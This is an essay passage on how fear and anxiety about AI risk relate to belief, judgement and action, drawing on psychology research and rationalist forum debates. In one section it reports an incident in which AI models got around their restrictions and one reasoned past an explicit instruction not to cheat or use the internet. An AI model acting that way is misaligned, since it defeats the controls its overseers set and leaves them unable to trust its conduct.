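Garfinkel added that people stay worried about risks that are hard to analyse because nothing reassures them. Climate scientists can test their models against past changes in temperature, whereas people who study AI risk rely heavily on analogies and abstract arguments. The community's special concern about AI might therefore mostly reflect how hard the risk is to analyse. Garfinkel still thought the concern could be reasonable, since nobody can rule out that better analysis would make the risk look worse.

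Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace to show how worry can predictably rise before it falls. People in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If the river is safe, a sign after one mile will tell them so. Most likely they will see no sign, and their risk will rise to 10%. Then, most likely, the waterfall will be small and the risk will be gone. The increase is only two points, however, so anyone who jumps to 50% on seeing no sign would need to justify it.

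This argument assumes that the later alarm would be a response to evidence. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows they will think a crash far more likely once on board but should not raise their estimate now. He trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen much more of it by then. Someone who thinks that fear of AI seen up close is more like the phobia can accept the arithmetic and still reject his conclusion. The argument also concerns only how probable doom is. Carlsmith warns that making doom vivid is not always productive, and he calls staying motivated and free of depression a separate art.

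### A reader whose feelings caught up

In the 2026 post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, someone who works for an AI safety organisation described the kind of shift that Carlsmith had wanted people to anticipate. They had put P(doom) at between 5% and 15%, based mostly on "vibes", and had scoffed at the idea that an AI would try to escape during a laboratory test. Then the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that swarms of OpenAI models had got around their restrictions. One model had reasoned its way past an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet. The writer now thought the world was heading for serious loss of control unless society responded, which they still thought it probably would.

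Whether such a jump is reasonable depends on how surprising the incident was. If the writer had started at 10% and given an incident like this a 50% chance, they could consistently have gone no higher than 20% when it happened. If they had given it a 5% chance, a much bigger jump would have been reasonable. Their scoffing suggests that they did think it very unlikely.

But the writer also offers a less flattering explanation. They had wanted a view they could tolerate emotionally, and the belief that nothing like this could happen was a "protective emotional buffer". If so, their earlier calm was the feeling that needed correcting. This is one person's recollection, and people who have just become alarmed may be too quick to see their earlier calm as self-protection. The post is more persuasive about what the change felt like. The writer was scared, but also less conflicted and surer that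 their work was worthwhile. They no longer had to reconcile an argument for worry with a deep sense that all would be well.

### Fear and anxiety as ways of finding out

The danger had not felt real to Carlsmith partly because he could not picture it. Nuclear war made him think of charred cities, but when he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford how to imagine AI killing everyone, the person said "whirling knives".

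The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had addressed this difficulty in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), a book about the ethics of powerful technology. He proposed a "heuristics of fear", meaning the use of fear to find out what matters. People often don't know what they value until they imagine losing it. Ordinary fear is little help with distant harms, which nobody has experienced and which may fall on people not yet born. Jonas therefore thought people have a duty to imagine the long-term effects of their actions, and a further duty to let what they imagine move them. He meant a fear that people take up deliberately on behalf of others, which is quite different from panic.

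Jonas also held that gloomy forecasts deserve more weight than hopeful ones when humanity's existence is at stake, because nobody has the right to gamble with it. Rationalists should find that harder to accept, since a forecast is not more likely to be true because it is worse. The idea is also hard to apply when there are gloomy forecasts both for building advanced AI and for not building it. Someone might fear, for instance, that humanity will fail to stop an engineered pandemic without advanced AI. Jonas's idea works better as advice about which possibilities to investigate first.

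The philosopher Charlie Kurth defends anxiety on similar grounds in *The Anxious Mind* (2018). In Kurth's view, anxiety about a possible threat or a difficult choice prompts people to stop, gather information and think again. For example, an engineer with a job offer from an AI company might not know whether accepting would make the technology safer or only bring it sooner. Unease might lead her to call people who have left the company, while a more relaxed candidate would simply sign. Kurth also sees this kind of anxiety as part of caring about making the right decision. In 2022 Kurth and Panu Pihkala, a researcher on environmental emotions, made a related case for the value of environmental anxiety.

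The engineer's unease, like the student's worry about an exam, stops being useful once she has made her calls and her decision. Anxiety about AI as a whole is especially likely to outlast its usefulness, because no one can find out by reading whether humanity will survive.

### The case for anger

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks people should be angry. He was replying to a forum post by tcelferact, who found the forum's bleak headlines hard to bear and asked writers to consider what action they wanted from readers. Others replied that truth should come before the emotional climate. Miller focused on which emotions get people to act together, and ranked despair, resignation and generalised anxiety among the least useful. He compared them to an animal playing dead, which may put off a predator but would not stop a reckless AI company. He argued that anger, moral outrage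 and a sense of betrayal make people band together against a threat.

Anger also depends less on a person's P(doom) than dread does. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may not be very frightened but may still be furious that a few companies are imposing it on eight billion people without asking them. The writer who felt the risk in their bones was both scared and angry, and accused OpenAI of covering things up. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan has argued that anger can be an apt response to injustice even when it makes matters worse for the angry person.

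Miller acknowledged that anger encourages tribalism, can motivate violence and gets in the way of objective analysis. These are serious problems for a community whose main project is reasoning well. Anger also has to be directed at a wrongdoer, and some people at AI companies sincerely believe they are reducing the danger. Miller worried that effective altruists who forbid themselves anger will be left with little beyond despair. That seems too gloomy, since Gowers, for one, offered to help without being especially alarmed.

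### Whether worried people do more

Research on climate change offers the closest evidence on whether lasting worry about a global danger is associated with action. In 2025 Clara Kühner, Hannes Zacher and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 94 studies of climate anxiety, covering more than 170,000 people in 27 countries. More anxious people tended to take more climate action, but they also tended to have lower wellbeing. A 2019 review of 106 studies by Anne van Valkengoed and Linda Steg looked at what predicts whether people prepare for hazards such as floods and heatwaves. Negative feelings such as worry were among the better predictors, ahead of knowledge and past experience of a hazard.

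Correlations between worry and behaviour in this field are often around 0.3. At that size, worry accounts for only about 9% of the variation in behaviour, so many worried people may do nothing, and many people who act may not be very worried.

The results also vary with the behaviour and the kind of worry measured. In a 2022 study of more than 12,000 people in 32 countries, Charles Ogunbode and colleagues found that climate anxiety was associated with greener everyday behaviour in 24 countries but with activism in only 12. It was associated with poorer mental wellbeing in 31. Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia developed a widely used scale of climate anxiety that asks about problems such as lost sleep and poor concentration. In 2020, they found that scores on it were not related to behaviour.

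Most of these studies measured worry and behaviour at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Worry may lead people to join a campaign, but campaigning may also make people worry more, because they hear more about climate change. People who care deeply about nature may be both more worried and more active for that reason. Participants usually reported their own behaviour, which they may have exaggerated. Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. In a 63-country experiment published in 2024, material that provoked negative emotions made people more willing to share climate information but did not get them to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting.

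A person worried about the climate can fly less or vote for a greener party, but few people have a comparably obvious step to take about AI. Worry about AI may therefore lead to action less often than worry about the climate does.

The case for concern supports attention and action much more clearly than it supports constant distress. Carlsmith argues that people should correct an estimate, and Grace argues that they should speak up. Even Yudkowsky's advice in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* to people who planned to work on AI safety "later" was undramatic. He suggested that every six months they spend a couple of hours on the best plan they could devise, do some useful work on it and publish it, even if it was not good enough.

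## What experiments show about anxiety and judgement

Yudkowsky advises people to sit down every six months and plan some useful work, which requires thinking clearly about something that frightens them. Anxiety could interfere by changing what they notice, how much they can hold in mind, how they read unclear evidence, how likely they think a disaster is and what they choose. Psychologists have tested each of these steps, but nearly always on different people with different tasks, so nobody can add the effects together.

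### Attention and working memory

A common test of attention to threat is the dot-probe task. A threatening picture and a neutral one appear briefly side by side, and then a dot appears where one of them was. A person who finds the dot faster when it replaces the threatening picture was probably already looking there. An older meta-analysis of more than 170 studies using this and similar tasks found that anxious people paid more attention to threats than calm people did. *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning* puts the gap between the two groups' averages at 0.45 standard deviations (d = 0.45) for threats shown for half a second or less. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen anxious person would show more of the bias than a randomly chosen calm one about 62% of the time.

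Later work has cast doubt on this result. Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral and ERP measures of attentional bias to threat*, found that reaction times in the dot-probe task were unreliable and did not correlate with anxiety. Kruijt, Parsons and Fox (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Bias at Baseline in RCTs of Attention Bias Modification*, examined scores that clinical trials had collected from anxious patients before treatment, and found no evidence that the patients' attention went to threats. Someone who says that anxious people can't help staring at bad news about AI is relying on a finding that psychologists now dispute.

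There is better evidence that anxious people have less control over their attention. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control* combined 58 studies of 8,292 people and found that attentional control was 0.58 standard deviations lower in the more anxious. They had more trouble ignoring distractions and switching between tasks, especially when the work was demanding. But the deficit was in efficiency (the time and effort a task took), not in how well people did it. An anxious researcher might take longer than a calmer colleague to read a technical report but understand it just as well.

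The psychologist Tim Moran's 2016 meta-analysis, *Anxiety and Working Memory*, found a similar gap in working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it. Across 177 samples and 22,061 people, those who reported more anxiety did worse. *Associations between anxiety and working memory components in clinically evaluated children* gives Moran's effect sizes as −0.41 for remembering shapes and positions and −0.34 for remembering words and sounds.

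It is less clear whether anxiety causes the poorer memory. *CPNE3 moderates the association between anxiety and working memory* notes that Moran found no consistent effect when experimenters made people anxious, for instance with emotional film clips. Other experimenters warn participants that they may get an electric shock at any moment. According to the review *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, this leaves people just as able to repeat back a string of digits, but it can disrupt tasks in which they must keep taking in new items and discarding old ones. The attentional-control meta-analysis, however, found no deficit in this kind of updating. Poor working memory may also make people anxious by making life harder to manage.

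Anxiety appears to do less damage outside the laboratory. Brumariu, Waslin and colleagues ran seven meta-analyses of anxiety and education, the largest with 37,203 participants, and found only very small links with academic achievement. Students can reread a chapter or start an essay early, and people who estimate the risk from AI can also take their time, unlike participants in a laboratory task that lasts half a second.

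### Reading unclear evidence

Much of the evidence about AI can be read in more than one way. Suppose a company reports that its model behaved better when it seemed to recognise a test. One reader concludes that the model is hiding its real aims, while another thinks it was responding to the test's wording, as it does with any other text.

When a situation is ambiguous, anxious people tend to choose the more threatening interpretation. Stuijfzand, Creswell and colleagues (2017), in *Is anxiety associated with negative interpretations of ambiguity in children and adolescents?*, pooled 345 results from 77 studies and found a medium association between anxiety and negative interpretations (d = 0.62). The association was stronger in older children, and stronger when the situation matched what the child was anxious about, as when a socially anxious child has to guess why classmates are laughing.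 Earlier reviews had found a robust association in adults. This step has some of the most consistent support of any between anxiety and judgement.

The anxious reading isn't necessarily mistaken, because the classmates may well be laughing at the child. Correlations also don't show that anxiety produced the reading, since a person who habitually sees threats in unclear situations has more to be anxious about. If a member of the rationalist community reads AI evidence grimly and feels anxious, either the grim reading or the anxiety could have come first.

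### From a mood to a probability

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published experiments in which people read a newspaper-style account of a death and then estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. The sad stories raised estimates about as much for unrelated causes as for similar ones. A story about a fire, for example, could make leukaemia seem more common, so readers were not simply learning about a particular danger.

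In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner argued that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. If they are right, Miller's call for anger about AI may lead campaigners to think the danger is smaller.

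*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans, using methods fixed in advance. It found the same link between fear and pessimism. An earlier draft by Lu and colleagues gives a correlation of −0.39 between people's general fearfulness and their optimism about their own futures, meaning that fearfulness accounted for about 15% of the variation in optimism. But fearful people were no less willing to choose a gamble over a sure outcome (a correlation of −0.03).

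When anger was analysed alone, angrier people were slightly more pessimistic (−0.15). They were more optimistic only when the analysis held fear and happiness constant. People who are both scared and angry about AI, like the writer who felt the risk in their bones, may therefore not become complacent. Lu and colleagues also tested hope. Because hope, like fear, involves uncertainty, the theory implied that hopeful people would be pessimistic about ambiguous events, but they were optimistic. The team did not repeat the study in which Lerner and Keltner had induced the emotions, so the replication supports a correlation but does not test the causal claim.

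The best causal evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lerner and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans, aged 13 to 88, for *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). They used pilot tests to find real news clips of the attacks that provoked either fear or anger (quoted in Schneier, *Security Perception*, 2008). Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the reverse. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

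This study is more relevant to AI than most because its respondents were afraid of the thing they were judging. On average, they gave themselves roughly a 20% chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year, which would have meant nearly 60 million injured Americans. Because these estimates were far too high, anger made people more accurate by lowering them, while fear made people less accurate by raising them. If people had instead greatly underestimated the risk, the same effects would have made the frightened respondents more accurate.

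*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found that living within 100 miles of the site was related to respondents' estimates of the risk from terrorism, but not from ordinary crime and other routine risks. In *What's the Risk?*, a study of 630 people at the extremes of worry, high worriers gave higher estimates than low worriers of their chance of encountering everyday things that frighten people (d = 0.36), but not of their chance of encountering a spider or a snake. Both results suggest a narrower effect than the general gloom that Johnson and Tversky described. A researcher who dreads AI might not overestimate the risk of a plane crash, so a good record on other subjects would not show that their judgement of AI is sound.

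People also have trouble seeing how their estimates have changed. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005), which followed up with the sample in late 2002, found that respondents' judgements had changed in line with their experiences, but that they did not recognise the change. The rationalist habit of recording a dated P(doom) is a partial remedy.

*A Terrible Future* reports an experiment in which people were asked to imagine being caught in a terrorist attack. An exploratory analysis found no significant difference in how likely they thought such attacks were. This suggests that month-by-month scenarios such as *AI 2027* may not distort readers' sense of how likely the events are. It also gives some reason to doubt Jonas's hope that picturing a distant harm will make people take it seriously.

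People who have a bad feeling about a technology tend to judge it both riskier and less useful, a pattern psychologists call the affect heuristic. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) repeated the classic experiment in two large studies and again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit across three technologies. But telling people that the benefits were low did not make them see more risk. Many rationalists both fear superintelligence and want it, which makes them a partial exception to the pattern.

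### What anxious people choose

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) is the largest summary of studies on fear and choice. It combines 136 results from 9,544 people, some of whom chose between gambles while others estimated risks. More fearful people took fewer risks or saw more risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. This pattern appeared in 127 of the 136 results, and there was little sign that leaving out unpublished studies had inflated the average.

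But the results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84. The average was 0.33 in studies of people with anxiety disorders and about half that in the rest. It was also higher when real money or another tangible reward was at stake. Stronger fear did not reliably go with a bigger effect, so we can't assume that the most frightened people have the most distorted judgement. A smaller meta-analysis of 28 experiments, *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), found that different emotions affect choices differently, but only partly as Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts.

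An anxious person might turn down a gamble because they dislike uncertainty itself, or because they mind losses more than they enjoy gains. *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety* separated these two motives in patients with anxiety disorders and found a stronger dislike of uncertainty but not of losses. In a laboratory, someone who dislikes uncertainty takes a guaranteed ten dollars over a gamble, but no AI policy has a guaranteed outcome. Such a person might want to halt development because nobody understands the systems, or continue it because nobody knows what a halt would lead to.

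A bolder claim is that strong feelings make people ignore probabilities. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. 35% chose the kiss when the prize was certain, and 70% did when there was only a 1% chance of getting it. In another of their experiments, people would pay almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock as to avoid a 99% chance. A critic of AI dread could use this to argue that frightened people respond to a 1% risk as if it were probable.

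The kiss result did not replicate. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with 7,218 people. 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, a record of replication attempts, lists no others. It includes no replication of the shock experiment, which is the one that concerns fear, so there is very little evidence that dread makes people ignore probability.

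The claim that fear is insensitive to the number of deaths has somewhat better support. *The Risks We Dread* reports four experiments in which people read that a disease, a gas leak or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town. They feared 100 deaths more than 10, but 1,000 no more than 100. This directly supports the limit on feeling that Yudkowsky admitted in 2007. It also means that the strength of someone's dread doesn't reliably show whether they are thinking of a disaster that kills millions or one that kills everyone.

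### The drivers after September 11

The best-known example of fear leading to a deadly choice comes from the same months as the terrorism survey. After the hijackings, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths with the average for the previous five years and estimated in 2004 that 353 extra people had died in the last three months of 2001. In 2006 he extended the count to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four planes.

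Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that flying would have become as dangerous as driving only if a disaster on the scale of September 11 had happened about once a month. Nobody in October 2001 could rule out further hijackings, so some caution was reasonable, but choosing a long drive over a flight for safety made sense only for someone who expected attacks about that often.

Other researchers dispute both the number and the cause. Garrick Blalock and colleagues adjusted for weather and existing trends and in 2009 published a higher estimate of as many as 2,300 deaths. In the same year, Jenny Su and colleagues found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, alongside a rise in drink- and drug-impaired driving. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse, which is a different explanation from people driving to avoid planes. Wolfgang Gaissmaier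 and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that driving had increased most in states with more highways and more cars per person, where it was easiest to drive instead of fly. Long security queues also put people off flying, and no analysis of road deaths can fully separate their effect from that of fear.

This pattern does not always recur. After bombs killed 191 people on Madrid's commuter trains in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no increase in driving or in road deaths. Spain had fewer cars per person and less of a driving culture than the United States, so fear may do this kind of harm only where people can easily switch to something more dangerous.

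With AI, the alternative might be to build superintelligence quickly, before someone careless does. People who feared the hijackers knew, or could have looked up, how dangerous the roads were, but nobody has comparable figures for a race to build superintelligence.

### When anxiety helps

Anxiety may also protect young people from fatal accidents. William Lee, Michael Wadsworth and Matthew Hotopf followed more than 4,000 Britons born in 1946. About 0.1% of those whose teachers had rated them as anxious in their teens died in accidents before the age of 25, compared with about 0.7% of the less anxious. The difference rests on at most thirty or so deaths. After 25 the advantage disappeared, and the more anxious people had higher death rates from other causes.

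Anxious people may also be quicker to raise an alarm. In a 2011 variation on the smoke-filled room experiment, Tsachi Ein-Dor and colleagues put each of 46 groups of three students in a room where a computer seemed to malfunction and give off smoke. Groups with members who were more anxious about their relationships noticed the smoke sooner. This result concerns a particular kind of anxiety, mainly fear of rejection, and a danger that people could see and smell. In experiments, people under threat of electric shock also get better at holding back a habitual response when given a rare signal to stop.

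Each of these benefits depends on a threat that is close and gives quick feedback. The anxious teenager who doesn't climb the pylon avoids a fall that afternoon. A person who has worried about AI since 2015 has had no such feedback on the main question, though their worry may have led them to notice warning signs that others ignored in the models.

### From the laboratory to a forecast about AI

If the correlation of 0.22 from Wake and colleagues applied to the 59 people at the February 2026 summit, whose median P(doom) was 25%, a respondent one standard deviation more anxious than average would give a P(doom) of roughly 31%. This estimate uses the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, which is about 1.82 units on that scale and implies a standard deviation of about 1.35 if the answers follow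 a bell curve. The more anxious respondent would then be about 0.22 × 1.35 ≈ 0.30 units above the median.

Six percentage points would matter to a careful forecaster, but they are small compared with the gap between 14% and 50%, so most of the disagreement at the summit would have to come from something else. The real effect on such people could be larger or smaller, and there are reasons to suspect either.

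Wake and colleagues mainly studied incidental fear, which is fear unrelated to the risk being judged. If a horror film changes someone's estimate of a gamble, the change is an error, because the film contains no information about the gamble. Fear of AI is different, because good evidence of danger should make people both more afraid and more pessimistic. A correlation between fear and pessimism among AI researchers would therefore not show that fear had distorted their judgement.

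Most experiments also last under an hour, and participants answer only once. Someone who has thought about AI for ten years has had many chances to catch a mistake made in a bad mood, and so have their friends. But they have also spent those years choosing what to read and whom to talk to, so a slight preference for grim interpretations could have built up. Research on repetitive negative thinking is closer to this situation than experiments that use film clips to change people's mood. *Perseverative Negative Thinking, Self-Control, and Executive Functioning in Symptoms of Depression* (Lopez, 2025) brings together 223 studies of such thinking, but they measure symptoms of depression and anxiety, not the accuracy of predictions.

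Expertise may not do much to protect people's judgement from fear. In 2015 Alain Cohn and colleagues asked 162 financial professionals to imagine either a booming market or a crashing one. Those who imagined a crash were more fearful and put less money into a risky investment. Later researchers found no such effect when they tried the same thing with students, so it is hard to know how much weight the original result deserves.

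No one seems to have published a direct test of how anxiety affects the judgement of people who forecast AI. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's finding that people with short and long timelines predicted the 2025 test scores about equally well. If dread came with short timelines and badly distorted people's view of AI progress, the short-timeline group should have predicted scores that were too high. But Epoch AI did not ask how anxious anyone was, and predicting next year's test scores correctly doesn't show that someone is right about whether AI will kill everyone. Forecasting sites could easily collect some of the missing evidence by asking people how anxious they feel whenever they enter a prediction that can be checked within a year.

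## The claim that AI dread is a misdirected threat response

Laboratory studies offer little evidence about people who have dreaded AI for years, but some of those people have tried to explain the experience themselves. Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012, after about a decade of trying to save the world, and left in 2018. In 2020 he concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". His 2022 post "Here's the exit" describes the addiction for others who want to stop. He accepts that the usual arguments for AI risk may be perfectly correct.

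### How the dread keeps going

Valentine's account starts with a pain that has nothing to do with AI. He compares the person who carries it to an alcoholic who drinks to numb a feeling of inadequacy. Drinking can help for an evening, but it does nothing about the cause, so the feeling comes back and the person drinks again. Valentine thinks that concentrating on the end of the world can work the same way, because it absorbs people so fully that they stop noticing what they feel in their bodies. When some of the pain gets through anyway, they think it is about AI.

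The body's threat response supplies the energy. When Valentine was most caught up in the fear, even the way his organisation dealt with rubbish at its workshops seemed to him to affect whether humanity would survive. He often found this thrilling, but at other times he collapsed into despair, and he describes a brush with severe depression and suicide.

Frightened people then keep the fear going by alarming the people they talk to, and alarming ideas spread partly because they are alarming. One reader of the post described friends who declared that the world was ending whenever a new model came out and competed to be the most worried because worry made them look clever.

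These parts don't have to occur together. From about age five to ten, another reader had been overwhelmed by the thought that everyone would die and the universe would run down. No group rewarded this child for being afraid, and the few adults who knew tried to be reassuring. A third reader knew two people in a similar spiral about the environment and suspected that they had an anxiety disorder or something like it. Worry about the planet gave them a respectable explanation for feeling bad, so they did not look for help. This account fits Valentine's idea that the distress comes first, but it doesn't require a hidden trauma or an addiction.

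### Danger within minutes

Valentine objects that panic prepares the body for an emergency when survival does not depend on the next few minutes. His objection also provides a test for this kind of dread. By this test, someone whose breathing quickens or whose blood pressure rises while reading about AI is caught in it. Valentine calls this state a hallucination, meaning that the body is reacting to a danger that is not physically present.

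One reader replied with the case of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take nearly 28 hours. Any given five minutes of work has only a 0.3% chance of opening the door, but a prisoner who felt no urgency might never get out.

Another reader answered that a pounding heart does not help the prisoner, because it prepares people to fight or run, while getting past a lock takes determined, methodical work. This is a good defence of the test, but it narrows it. A threat response may be little help against a slow danger, but that does not make urgency a mistake. Someone with a resting pulse of 60 can work on AI safety every weekend because they think time is short, and the test cannot show whether they are right.

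Even the narrower test fails too many people. A woman whose doctor calls to say that a lump is malignant will probably feel her heart race, although she can do nothing about the cancer until her next appointment. Her body may be preparing for the wrong kind of action, but she has understood the news. The test also ignores probability. People fail it if their hearts race, whether they put P(doom) at 1% or 90%, so failing is no evidence that an estimate is too high.

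One reader had the opposite worry, that staying calm might mean they did not really believe in the danger. They pictured the catastrophe to see whether they would feel anything, and felt something closer to a calm, meditative sadness than to panic. They tentatively agreed with Valentine that a threat that is not minutes away should not trigger a fight-or-flight response.

### Getting sober before helping

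Valentine also claims that people cannot meaningfully help with the real problem until they are "sober", meaning that they have faced the pain and no longer need the distraction. Until then, whatever they do about AI will be at least partly a way of avoiding the pain, and they cannot tell for themselves which part is useful. He thinks trying harder in this state makes matters worse.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often turn out badly and that many rationalists make them. But he objected to framing the choice as one between staying drunk and getting sober. He expected that people who were still coming to terms with their emotions had done almost all the important work in history. He also thought that "deal with your trauma first" had the same fault as the belief that one must track every variable for AI to go well, because each puts one task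 ahead of everything else. Another reader had seen several friends become paralysed by the idea that they must heal before they could do anything.

Valentine replied that he meant only this one pattern, not all trauma. He saw basically no point in people working on AI risk unless they had dealt with it, or had at least learned to notice it and reliably stop it from steering them. Ngo rejected this narrower claim too.

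Ngo's argument is stronger. Valentine's one example of the harm is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, and he does not show that fear of AI contributed to it. In laboratory studies, anxious people tend to work more slowly but not much worse, which suggests that anxiety hinders people without making them unable to help. One reader proposed giving the same research problem to two groups, one in "doom mode" and one in "sober mode". If the frightened group made real progress, the strong claim would be false, even if the calm group made more.

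### Whom the account fits

Some readers immediately recognised themselves in the description. One had been "spiraling really badly" in 2018 and felt they had escaped by luck. Another had found the community at a vulnerable time and suffered severe distress that fixed on its ideas. This reader thought some of those ideas could help set off a breakdown, but did not blame rationalist culture for their distress. A third, who still thought AI might kill everyone, said the description closely matched how they used to operate and that the advice would have improved both their health and their work.

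A fourth had spent a lot of time going over AI strategy as escapism, and said that learning to stop had been a key step towards making progress on the problem. They shared Valentine's diagnosis but had rarely used Valentine's remedy of examining their feelings. Building a steadier social life and setting themselves strict rules had helped more.

Other readers said the description did not match their inner experience at all. One said they still believed AGI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another agreed and added that they had never been drawn to stories about saving the world. They would much rather build new things, and were disappointed that circumstances did not allow it.

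Valentine answered that he had not written the post for them, and perhaps not for most people on the site. That reply was sensible, but it does not match the post, where he says that anyone in terror of the end of the world must be living in an illusion, and that LessWrong as a group is not really about dealing with AI. One critical commenter called this the typical mind fallacy, which is assuming that other people's minds work like one's own. The commenter thought many members needed the central message, but objected that Valentine had noticed a mistake of his own and presumed that everyone else was making it.

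The same critic accused Valentine of constructing his argument so that he could dismiss any evidence against it. When an imagined reader asks about the real AI problem, Valentine answers that the need to ask comes from the addiction. He also warns that people's thoughts will keep them from noticing the underlying fear, so looking inward and finding none would not prove him wrong. Another reader pointed out that one could say all this to a Red Sox baseball fan.

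The charge is fair to the post as written, though in the comments Valentine accepted that some readers did not have the problem. He had no way to tell them apart from readers who had it and could not see it. One commenter suggested listing a dozen signs of the problem and finding out how many people had each. Without something like that, the replies show that the account fits some people, but not whether they are a tenth of the community or most of it.

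### A proposal to reconsider in 2028

Valentine returned to the subject in mid-2025 with a more cautious post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He proposed that the community pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today". He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. He wasn't asking anyone to stop yet, and had even preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

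Valentine expected that by 2028 people would say that timelines had turned out slightly longer than they had thought, but that AGI was now about to arrive. A friend had compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever but actually repeats. When Valentine's parents were young, people warned them that the air would become unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the 21st century. His parents had stopped taking such fears seriously. His father thought that people who cannot face their own deaths see the end of the world in real but smaller problems.

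Valentine's own model goes back further, to distress from before a child can speak. He imagines that the adult still carries a traumatised infant who wants to be held and can only cry. The adult "cries" by describing the world as horrifying. When other people agree, the infant feels heard but still not held, and cries louder. In a group of such people, each round of agreement would make the doom seem worse, even if the problem they were discussing was real.

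He also questioned whether frightening people works. Alarm helps if the house is on fire, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, people who stay alarmed will be exhausted long before they find a way out.

One reader called the post a much more reasonable version of "Here's the exit". Valentine now said it was possible that nothing like his model was going on, and that there needed to be an honest way to check. He offered the infant as one example of how a group might come to fixate on doom, and was not attached to it. In the comments, Nate Showell suggested another, that apocalyptic belief gives people an excuse to ignore problems such as overdue bills and dirty dishes. Another commenter thought that people with unusual concerns are lonely, and that worrying about short timelines together gives them company. This commenter also claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised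 than most of the community but to have much longer timelines, which fits poorly with the idea that distress leads people to forecast earlier dates.

Some commenters objected to any psychological explanation of the belief. One called it too close to "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's word for assuming that people are wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. Another said that the danger of building superintelligence without reliable ways to control it does not depend on whether Hinton was held as a baby.

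### Why the date was a poor choice

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI most likely between about 2032 and 2037. He said that roughly 80% of the recorded predictions therefore implied a quiet 2028, and that most people did not expect anything particularly terrible by then. Valentine had not known this. Almost everything he heard was about the next few years. Another commenter said that outsiders would easily get the same impression, because the most alarming forecasts were the best publicised. Habryka agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines.

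A quiet 2028 would be only weak evidence. Suppose someone puts P(doom) at 25% and thinks that a fifth of that risk, or 5 percentage points, comes before 2028. If 2028 arrives safely, the estimate should fall to 20/95, or about 21%. Another commenter noted that a delay is little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be once it exists.

Others objected to the timing. One wanted people to relax now and work hardest near the end, and thought the reverse was exactly the wrong policy. Another thought effort was more valuable now, while governments and the public were still making up their minds.

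Valentine accepted that he had made mistaken assumptions about the date, but he was unhappy with the alternative of waiting ten years. He predicted that people would then find new reasons not to reconsider, and said that a claim nobody could check for a decade started to sound like astrology.

### What had happened by December 2026

AI plainly changed between mid-2025 and December 2026, thirteen months before Valentine's date. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores, ahead of the earlier trend. One commenter on the post had expected language models to stall before 2028, if they had not already.

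Another commenter put the chance that current methods would lead to superintelligence at about 80%, and said it would drop to about 70% if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). By the averaging rule that Carlsmith uses, the commenter must have given such a paper at least a one-in-three chance, because with any lower chance its appearance would have to raise the 80% above 100%. If they gave it a 50% chance, their estimate should now be 90%.

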